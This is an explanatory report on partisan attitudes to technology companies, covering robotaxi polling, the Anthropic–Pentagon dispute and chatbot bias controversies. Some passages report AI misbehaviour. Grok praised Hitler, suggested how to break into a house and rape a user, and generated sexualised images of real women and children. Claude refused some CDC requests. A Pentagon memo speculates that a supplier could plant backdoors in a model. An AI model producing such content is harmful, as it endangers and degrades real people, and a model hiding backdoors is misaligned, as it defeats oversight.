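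EVIR surveyed 8,000 people and published the results at the start of July 2025, just after the launch. *'No Sign Of Recovery'* (Kothari, 2025) gives the results by party. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, whereas Waymo's also use radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Among Democrats, 65% thought Tesla's software should use radar and lidar too, as did 59% of independents and 61% of Republicans. A rule requiring these sensors would sound neutral but would bind Tesla and barely affect Waymo. Democrats already disliked Tesla far more than Republicans did, so if dislike of Musk were driving the demand for restrictions, the gap between the two parties should have been much larger than four points.

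Two things complicate these results. Musk and Trump had just fallen out, so some Republicans who would have defended Tesla in March may have been willing to restrict it in July. Most people also know very little about lidar, so many respondents were probably reacting to the description in the question.

The same survey found that about two-thirds wanted a ban until the technology was proven safe, but reports differ on which technology. Hoffman describes a ban on "full self-driving cars", which would include Waymo's. Kothari describes a ban on Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Tesla software that steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. Which one people had in mind affects whether the result reflects concern about Tesla or about driverless cars in general.

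In a later July wave of the survey, respondents read a critical news excerpt about Tesla's robotaxi launch. Afterward, half were less interested in the service and 53% were less confident in its safety (Harikrishnan, 2025). Bad news puts people off most products, so EVIR would have needed to show another group the same excerpt with Waymo's name in it to find out whether the Tesla name added anything.

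EVIR asked more than 8,000 consumers about FSD again in August. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025) reports that 48% thought it should be illegal and 35% thought it should be legal. 70% wanted autonomous vehicles to have both lidar and cameras, 3% preferred cameras alone, and 71% wanted the government to mandate both. A Miami jury had recently awarded $329 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, an older Tesla system, and the verdict may have made opinion more negative. EVIR weighted the sample by education, race, gender, age, income and geography but not by party, so a sample with too many Democrats could have made Tesla look somewhat more unpopular than it was.

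EVIR's March 2026 poll of 2,081 people came closer to comparing the firms, because it showed respondents Tesla's robotaxi crash record next to Waymo's. *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that after seeing the records, 87% were concerned about the safety of Tesla's service, and 81% thought Tesla should not offer rides without a safety monitor, an employee on board who can step in. Those answers may be a reasonable response to the figures, but the poll didn't ask anyone to judge the same figures with the company names swapped.

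In the same poll, 42% of respondents said they would never consider using a robotaxi, even when asked to assume that robotaxis were "100 percent safe". Given a choice between a perfectly safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, 12% chose the robotaxi and 56% chose the driver. Some respondents may not have believed the premise, but many evidently object to robotaxis for reasons beyond the risk of crashes, and those reasons apply to Waymo as much as to Tesla.

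### Two safety records

Waymo's safety record is good enough that a leading critic had to revise his case against it. Sam Schwartz, a former traffic commissioner of New York City, runs a transport research programme at Hunter College. In July 2026 his team reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, such as Ubers. The team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious flaws, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). The revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer crashes causing injury and 87% fewer causing serious injury or death. Schwartz conceded that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound", but said there were still problems.

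Waymo doesn't carry passengers in New York, so the study compares its driving in other cities with that of New York drivers in New York. The 62% could be smaller or larger in Manhattan traffic. Crash rates also miss some of what goes wrong. In Texas, one Waymo tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove onto a flooded road (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Hawkins mentions Waymos driving past stopped school buses. In San Francisco, Waymo drew public scrutiny over Fourth of July traffic jams and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

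Tesla has much less of a record to judge. In March 2026 its robotaxis ran only in Austin. In September, as Tesla launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, Fortune (2026) reported that the company still had fewer cabs and trips than Waymo. A small fleet can have a good or poor crash rate by luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles. A large fleet that drives 100 million miles and has 40 such crashes, where humans would have had 100, is clearly safer than human drivers. A small fleet that drives one million miles and has one crash appears to match them, but its true rate could plausibly be anything from a fortieth to more than five times theirs.

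Tesla's crash record is also hard to interpret because employees acting as safety monitors could intervene. It measured the software and the employee together, so it doesn't show how the software would have done alone. Tesla has since started removing the monitors. The cars also rely on cameras, which leaves them without a second kind of sensor when the cameras fail in glare or darkness, though Tesla could in principle overcome this with better software.

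These differences justify treating the two firms differently. A regulator could require any company to show a low crash rate over many millions of miles before removing its safety monitors. Such a rule would currently favour Waymo without naming either firm. Someone who wants Tesla's robotaxis restricted and Waymo's allowed may simply want evidence of safety.

The SELF DRIVE Act might make that evidence harder to get. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft bill required less crash reporting than the federal safety regulator already did and let manufacturers hide the details of crashes on public roads. That is a reason for anyone who cares about safety to oppose the bill, even if they like driverless cars.

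### Massachusetts and New York

Concern about crashes does not easily explain why Democratic states have kept out Waymo, which has the better safety record, and dislike of Musk does not explain it either. Massachusetts offers a clearer reason.

In 2026 the administration of Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, planned to include a provision in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill meant to attract investment, that would in effect have let companies like Waymo operate driverless taxis. The state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, then met labour leaders, including representatives of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. The governor's office dropped the provision that spring, but the reason became public only when the *Boston Globe* reported it at the end of November, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts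 to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026).

Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the newspaper that unions were "a pretty substantial voting bloc". He also said that policymakers find it hard to choose a direction without knowing the total effect on society. Healey had been willing to allow the cars but changed position after hearing from the people whose work they would replace, although the cars' safety had not changed.

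The drivers' material interest in the outcome is a real difference between the cases, not a bias. Their objection applies to every firm that replaces drivers. They would be selective only if they opposed Waymo and accepted Tesla, but they opposed a provision that would have helped both.

Opposition is broader in New York. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. But Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, supported the legislative priorities of both Uber and Waymo, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). The two companies together spent more than $15 million lobbying state officials in the first half of 2026. Most of that was not for a robotaxi campaign, since $12.7 million was spent by an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to car insurance.

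Waymo has since tried to shift the debate to safety. In September, a group it backs began campaigning for self-driving cars in New York on traffic safety grounds, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. Its members include Christine Quinn, a Democrat who once led the City Council. The safety argument has good evidence behind it, but it does not address the concerns of taxi drivers who expect to lose their income to self-driving cars.

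In November Charles Allen, who chairs the transport committee of Washington, DC's council, revised his driverless-car bill so that it would also give rideshare drivers the right to organise and bargain collectively, which federal labour law generally does not give independent contractors. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) says that no other city has attempted this. The bill would also limit each operator to 200 vehicles and set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible ones. Both sides in these disputes can appeal to disability access, since a driverless taxi may let a blind person travel alone but is useless to a wheelchair user who cannot get into it.

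### Divisions inside each party

In Congress, the 12–11 vote on the SELF DRIVE Act followed party lines. Republicans wanted a federal framework to speed up deployment, and Democrats objected to overriding state safety powers so early, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, argued that the cars would save lives by reducing human error. Dingell still expected a bipartisan law eventually, which suggests that she objected to this draft rather than to driverless cars.

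In May, by contrast, a different House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which would create the first federal rules for driverless lorries. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) notes that the act might also preempt some state and local rules. Lorry drivers have at least as much to lose as taxi drivers, so the vote should have been closer if Democrats were voting on their convictions about jobs. But the lorry provisions were a small part of a $580 billion bill that funds roads, bridges and railways, and members may have supported it for that funding. Together, the two votes are poor evidence of how either party feels about driverless vehicles.

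Some Republicans argue that the country needs driverless vehicles to keep up with foreign competitors, usually China. Vince Fong, the California Republican who wrote the lorry provisions, warned that other nations were rapidly adding autonomous lorries to their supply chains (Office of Rep. Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). Others on the right argue that driverless cars are safer, as Waymo's Democratic allies do in New York. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026), a column in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, blames an industry that profits from road injuries for holding back safer cars.

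Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, disagrees with most of his party and has called for a human driver to remain in the vehicle. His position is close to that of the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers and has long been allied mostly with Democrats. The union's California branch filed a lawsuit in August 2026. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the suit as an attempt to block the technology. Hawley gains little with the Trump administration by taking this side, so party loyalty is an unlikely motive. More likely motives are a wish to appeal to working-class voters and a sincere belief that protecting drivers' jobs is worth delaying driverless vehicles.

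Some Democrats who want new rules are not acting for the unions. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced a bill to set national standards so that driverless cars do not obstruct emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Leaders in San Francisco, where robotaxis have operated for years, supported the bill, which would allow the cars to stay on the road.

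## Anthropic and the Pentagon

People who worry about AI usually want the government to restrain the companies that make it, but in early 2026 an AI company wanted restraints that the government wanted to remove. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US military use it for two purposes, and the Trump administration responded by cutting the company off from federal work. Pollsters asked Americans about the issue two days before Donald Trump attacked the company and again less than two weeks afterwards, so the results come close to testing how a party cue affects opinion about an AI company.

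### Two limits and a deadline

The most detailed account of the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled for Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without human control. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

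That autumn, officials planning a wider deployment told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

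Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

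At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. These statements gave Republicans and Democrats who had never heard of Anthropic a clear signal of which side to take.

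Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that a model is a "black box" in which a hostile supplier could hide biases or back doors. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Government lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public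 health agency.

The broader argument is about who should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, said in a statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say over Amodei.

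Anthropic replied that it had no such veto in practice. It couldn't see, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, and any new version had to pass the Pentagon's tests first. The two limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

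During the lawsuit, the government backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Its remaining justification was that officials did not trust Anthropic. Distrust can be a reasonable ground for caution, because a company's values influence how it trains a model and therefore what the model will refuse to do. But a day after the designation, which treated Anthropic as a hostile supplier, Michael was still trying to close a deal with the company. By April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

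A person can think the Pentagon was entitled to drop Anthropic but wrong to punish the company. Lin took that position, and Anthropic did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business. Pollsters mostly asked people to take one side or the other.

### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had designated it under two statutes, as Parloff explains on the legal site *Lawfare*. Lin, a Biden appointee in San Francisco, heard one, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other.

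Lin temporarily blocked the administration's measures in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising them, denied it a chance to respond and exceeded the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". MeriTalk reported that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused the two uses, and rejected the claim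 of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined him, are Trump appointees. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, and at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Politically varied groups also filed briefs for Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former military service secretaries and Catholic theologians on its side. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government. Trade associations whose members sell to the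 government also backed Anthropic, and they had a commercial interest in limiting what the Pentagon can do to a contractor.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The designation it is challenging was still in force in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may settle the question for future disputes, since a defence bill would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, 2026).

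### From 8 points to 64

On 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). From 8 to 12 March, after the posts and the designation, Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters whether they sided with Anthropic or with Hegseth, and published the results in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

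| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| ITIF, 25 February | AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| ITIF, 25 February, people aware of the dispute | Penalising Anthropic is government overreach | 57% | 39% | 18 |
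| Change Research, 8–12 March | Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The partisan gap first widens from 8 points to 15, which can be explained without a party cue. The question behind the first row mentioned no tradeoff, while the one behind the second set the company's limits against giving the military full access for national security. Support fell by 15 points among Democrats and 22 among Republicans, as one would expect if Republicans give more weight to military needs.

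The increase in the partisan gap from 15 points to 64 is much larger, and sampling error can't account for it. Republican support for the company fell by 29 points, from 43% to 14%, and Democratic support rose by 20, from 58% to 78%. Both changes are in the direction a party cue would produce, with Republicans following Trump and Hegseth and Democrats reacting against them.

The third row helps narrow down the cause. Morning Consult asked about Anthropic's own dispute two days before Trump's post, and the gap was only 18 points. Among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44% called the penalties necessary and 39% called them overreach. In Change Research's poll, by contrast, Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. If the company's name alone had divided the parties, much of that division should have appeared in February.

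Change Research nevertheless wrote in its summary that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines, though the degree varies". That is true of Democrats and of independents, who favoured Anthropic by 60% to 17%, but not of Republicans, and three sentences later Change Research described their positions as reversed.

### Other reasons the gap could have grown

The two polls differ in almost every way that matters for comparing them. One sampled adults and the other registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely and may have firmer party loyalties. Circumstances had also changed. By 2 March, Michael's memo was referring to active military operations, which may have made some Republicans less willing to accept limits on the armed forces, regardless of what Trump had written about Anthropic.

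The two polls also gave respondents different arguments. Morning Consult mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By its own description, Change Research told people that Anthropic's rules limited military uses "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. It did not say which uses Anthropic objected to. A Republican who dislikes autonomous weapons had a reason to side with Anthropic in the first poll, but in the second might have thought the company was obstructing ordinary military work.

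The answer options also affect the results. Before naming anyone, Change Research asked what should happen when an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. 42% would let the company decide, 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise and 17% would let the military use the software regardless. When the same people had to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, without a compromise option, 47% chose Anthropic and 31% chose Hegseth. The military's side gained 14 points, which could have come entirely from people who had wanted a compromise. Change Research's summary breaks down the first question by sex but not by party. The party figures would make a better comparison than anything in the table, because the same voters answered both questions within a few minutes.

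Some of these objections are weaker than others. Independents chose Anthropic by more than three to one when asked the same question, so the wording did not push everyone towards Hegseth. Voters from military families, who would have the most to lose if software failed in combat, sided with Anthropic by 44% to 35%, so closeness to the armed forces does not explain the Republican answers well. A party cue probably accounts for a good part of the widening, but these two polls cannot show how much.

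### Principles on each side

Some people based their position on a principle. Several Trump voters told Change Research that a company that signs a defence contract must let the government use its product freely. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to hold its forks in their right hand. An independent said the company could not accept $200 million and then decide how the military would use the technology.

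The second complaint is wrong about the order of events, because the limits were in Anthropic's terms before the agreement and the Pentagon wanted to change them. A better argument is that a buyer may set new terms when it wants a new deployment, and a seller who dislikes them can leave. That justifies ending the contract, but it doesn't obviously justify telling every other defence contractor to stop dealing with the firm. A voter who cared only about contracts might have sided with Hegseth on ending the contract and with Anthropic on the instruction to other contractors.

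Democrats also had a principled case for supporting Anthropic. In ITIF's poll, 63% of them thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous, compared with 45% of Republicans, so they had more reason to value a company that refused to take part in it. Most Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and people who distrust the regulator may accept a company's own limits as the next best protection.

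Republicans and Democrats both took unusual positions on the rights of business in this dispute. Republicans usually defend companies against government orders, and Democrats usually argue that companies should not write their own rules. Many Republicans accept a baker's argument that conscience entitles him to refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, while many Democrats reject it. The cases differ, since a couple turned away by a shop has a claim to equal treatment that the Pentagon does not. Still, voters who reasoned only from their general view of what companies owe the state would often have disagreed with their party.

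The parties disagreed much less about the limits themselves. In February, 81% of each party said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 74% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans said using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant was unconstitutional. A Republican can hold both views and still think Congress or the military, rather than a supplier, should impose the limits. The 64-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Republicans were unconcerned about autonomous weapons or surveillance.

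### Who had heard of Anthropic

Many people chose a side without knowing much about the company or the dispute. On 25 February, 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about it. From 13 to 20 March, just after Change Research's poll, a team at the California Institute of Technology asked 2,187 registered voters which technology companies they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that 47% had heard of Anthropic and 74% had heard of OpenAI. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic.

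If the two parties are about the same size and 47% of their members combined had heard of Anthropic, then roughly 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had. Yet 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Even if everyone who had heard of Anthropic sided with their party's majority, at least 21% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans must have done so without having heard of it. These are rough figures from two different samples, but they show that many answers can't have been based on an opinion of the company.

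Those respondents had only the question's short descriptions and the name of Trump's defence secretary, Hegseth, to inform their answers, so his name may have mattered more than Anthropic's. The corporate reputation scores are consistent with this, since Democrats and Republicans rated Anthropic within a point of each other later that spring.

The Democrats were more familiar with Anthropic, perhaps because they had read more about the dispute or because they were more likely to remember a company that had stood up to Trump.

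### An experiment to separate the causes

A survey experiment could separate these explanations by asking everyone the same question, with the same answer options and arguments for each side, while randomly varying four details.

| Detail | One version | The other version | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | "The defence secretary" | Pete Hegseth | A party cue from the administration |
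| Company | "An AI company" | Anthropic | A reaction to the firm |
| Limits | "Rules to prevent misuse" | No autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans | A judgement about the uses themselves |
| Timing | The company added the limits after signing | The limits were in the original contract | A principle about keeping to contracts |

Respondents would say separately whether the company should be allowed to keep its limits, whether the Pentagon should stop buying from it, and whether other contractors should have to drop it too. If Republican support for the company fell sharply when Hegseth's name appeared but barely moved when the timing changed, the principle about contracts would have had little to do with their answers. If support rose when respondents learned that the limits had been there from the start, the voters who complained about the $200 million were sincere.

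Varying four details in two ways each produces 16 versions of the question, but the sample need not be enormous, because half of all respondents see each version of a given detail. Detecting a ten-point effect of Hegseth's name in each party would take about 800 Republicans and 800 Democrats, with each party split evenly between the two versions of that detail. Testing whether his name matters more when the limits are vague would take roughly four times as many respondents.

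Hegseth and Anthropic provide a cue in only one political direction, so a second experiment should reverse it. Respondents would read about an invented company with a conservative founder that refuses, for reasons of conscience, to let a Democratic administration use its AI for some lawful purpose. If Republicans then defended the company and Democrats defended the government, neither party could claim that its answer in March came from a settled view of companies and the state.

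Many people would now recognise Anthropic even in the version that doesn't name it, so the experiment would underestimate how much the names matter. It would also measure how strong the cues are today, after months of lawsuits and news coverage, rather than in the fortnight when most voters first heard of the dispute.

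## Chatbot bias, from Gemini to Grok

Republicans were calling Google's chatbot Gemini "woke", an insult for socially progressive views, two years before Donald Trump used the word about Anthropic. Democrats later objected to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In both cases, politicians mostly complained about a firm they associated with the other side. Their reactions depended heavily on the firm, although the two chatbots did not behave equally badly.

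### Google's images

In February 2024 users found that Gemini, Google's chatbot and image generator, drew Black founding fathers and a female pope, and showed gay couples when asked for straight ones. Google paused images of people a day after admitting the problem, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). The historical errors were a side effect of trying to reduce bias. In a statement quoted by GZERO Media, the company said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for cases where a range made no sense.

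Austin Knudsen, Montana's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google six days after the pause. In the letter, published by the Montana Department of Justice (2024), he also complained about Gemini's text answers, including its refusal to say whether Hamas was a terrorist organisation. He argued that Google may have broken Montana's consumer protection law by promising accurate information while designing Gemini to favour the company's politics. He demanded internal messages, the names of the employees responsible, and Google's communications about AI with the Biden administration and the Chinese government.

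The Republican senator Josh Hawley wanted Google's chief executive to testify under oath and Congress to break up the big technology companies, according to the Office of Senator Hawley (2024). He also wanted to repeal Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so that Americans could sue AI companies. He had already introduced a bipartisan bill to exclude generative AI from that protection.

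In June 2024 the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and JD Vance sent Google a milder letter (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). They thanked the company for responding quickly, asked whether it had known about the errors before release, and proposed no penalty. The press release, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), was much more partisan, linking Gemini to "climate alarmism" and COVID lockdowns.

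No Democratic officeholder appears to have publicly criticised Gemini over the episode. Democrats may have seen little left to demand once Google had paused the feature, and they may have been more forgiving of an error made in pursuit of a goal they shared.

### The "woke AI" order

After Trump returned to office, Republicans could use federal power as well as write letters. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents from 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products.

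In July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had placed Trump last, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey said that presenting such answers as neutral fact might break the state's law against deceptive business practices.

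Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that Bailey had not written to xAI, although Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" that week. His legal theory would have applied equally to xAI, because the company marketed Grok as "truth-seeking". Two legal scholars told Platformer that his demand was unconstitutional or absurd. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that a New York regulator could not use her power over insurers to punish a gun group's speech, and Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago applied the same principle to Bailey. Bailey himself had sued the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts.

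On 23 July, Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, unless they are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings, another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a third that put avoiding misgendering ahead of preventing a nuclear apocalypse. It does not mention Grok's praise of Hitler two weeks earlier. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

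The order applies only to models the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. A company that breaks the order's terms can lose its contract and have to pay to have its system removed. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal-leaning legal institute, objected that the order would encourage censorship and make AI less reliable. A government may reasonably refuse to buy a biased product, but companies usually sell the same models to the public, so the government's view of what is neutral could also affect the answers everyone else gets.

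Read literally, the order also covers right-wing bias. It lets companies comply by disclosing their instructions to a model, and xAI has already published Grok's. Grok would have more trouble meeting the requirement that models be truthful.

### Grok's praise of Hitler

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025 not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler for hours on X, Musk's social network. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and raping him. xAI later blamed an "unintended update", according to Jewish Insider.

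Two groups in Congress wrote to Musk that month, and neither proposed a law or a penalty. In the first letter, House members asked what xAI had changed and called for the posts to come down (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok*, 2025). Don Bacon of Nebraska was the only Republican to sign. In the second, members of both chambers asked how xAI tested Grok for antisemitism before releasing updates (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). The Republican signatories were James Lankford of Oklahoma and Chris Smith of New Jersey. The questions about testing were close to those Lummis, Lee and Vance had asked Google a year earlier.

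Jewish Democrats in the House also questioned a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that xAI received days after the posts, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). The Pentagon also gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, so xAI's award is weak evidence of special treatment. But the Democrats had a reason to single out xAI, because only its chatbot had just praised Hitler.

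### Sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to make and edit images. People used them to undress real women and children in photographs. Over 24 hours in early January, Grok posted about 6,700 sexually explicit or suggestive images an hour to X, while the five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 (Office of Congresswoman Dean, *Dean, Klobuchar, and Salazar Demand DOJ Investigation into Grok*, 2026).

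Dean and Senator Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, joined the Florida Republican María Elvira Salazar in asking the Justice Department to investigate. All three had helped write the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the people shown, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports that the first person convicted under the law, in April 2026, was an Ohio man who had made and shared such images.

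Congress also focused on users. On 13 January the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make the images, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told The Independent he was "certainly in favor of it". The bill does not cover the companies that build the AI.

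Republicans in Congress said much less about xAI's own responsibility. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told NOTUS that she had invited every Republican on the committee to sign a letter to Musk and none had. Lindsey Graham, an outspoken critic of online child abuse, declined to answer NOTUS's questions. Asked whether xAI should face consequences, Hawley said, "Well, probably not." He knew of no federal law the company had broken, and he wanted new protections for children and their parents. In 2024, he had wanted to break up Google and let people sue, although he hadn't accused it of breaking federal law either.

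Other Republicans were tougher. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told NOTUS that companies like xAI "absolutely" should not be creating such images. Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act with Klobuchar, called the images unlawful and said "guardrails should be put in place". According to The Blaze, X users responded by asking Grok for sexualised pictures of Cruz, and Grok produced them.

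| Letter | Democrats signing | Republicans signing | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Google about Gemini, June 2024 | 0 | 3 | Answers about accuracy and testing |
| House letter to Musk about antisemitism, July 2025 | 19 | 1 | Removal of the posts and an explanation |
| Joint letter to Musk about antisemitism, July 2025 | 14 | 2 | Answers about testing |
| Lofgren's letter to Musk about sexual images, January 2026 | Committee members | 0 | Answers about the images |
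| To the Justice Department about Grok, January 2026 | 2 | 1 | An investigation |

The requests are similar, but the signatures mostly follow party lines. Signatures are an imperfect measure of concern. Members often sign what their colleagues circulate, and many Republicans may never have been asked to sign the 2025 letters. Lofgren's invitation makes the refusals in 2026 more informative. Eight senators also avoided singling out either firm by writing to X and other AI companies together about such images, according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

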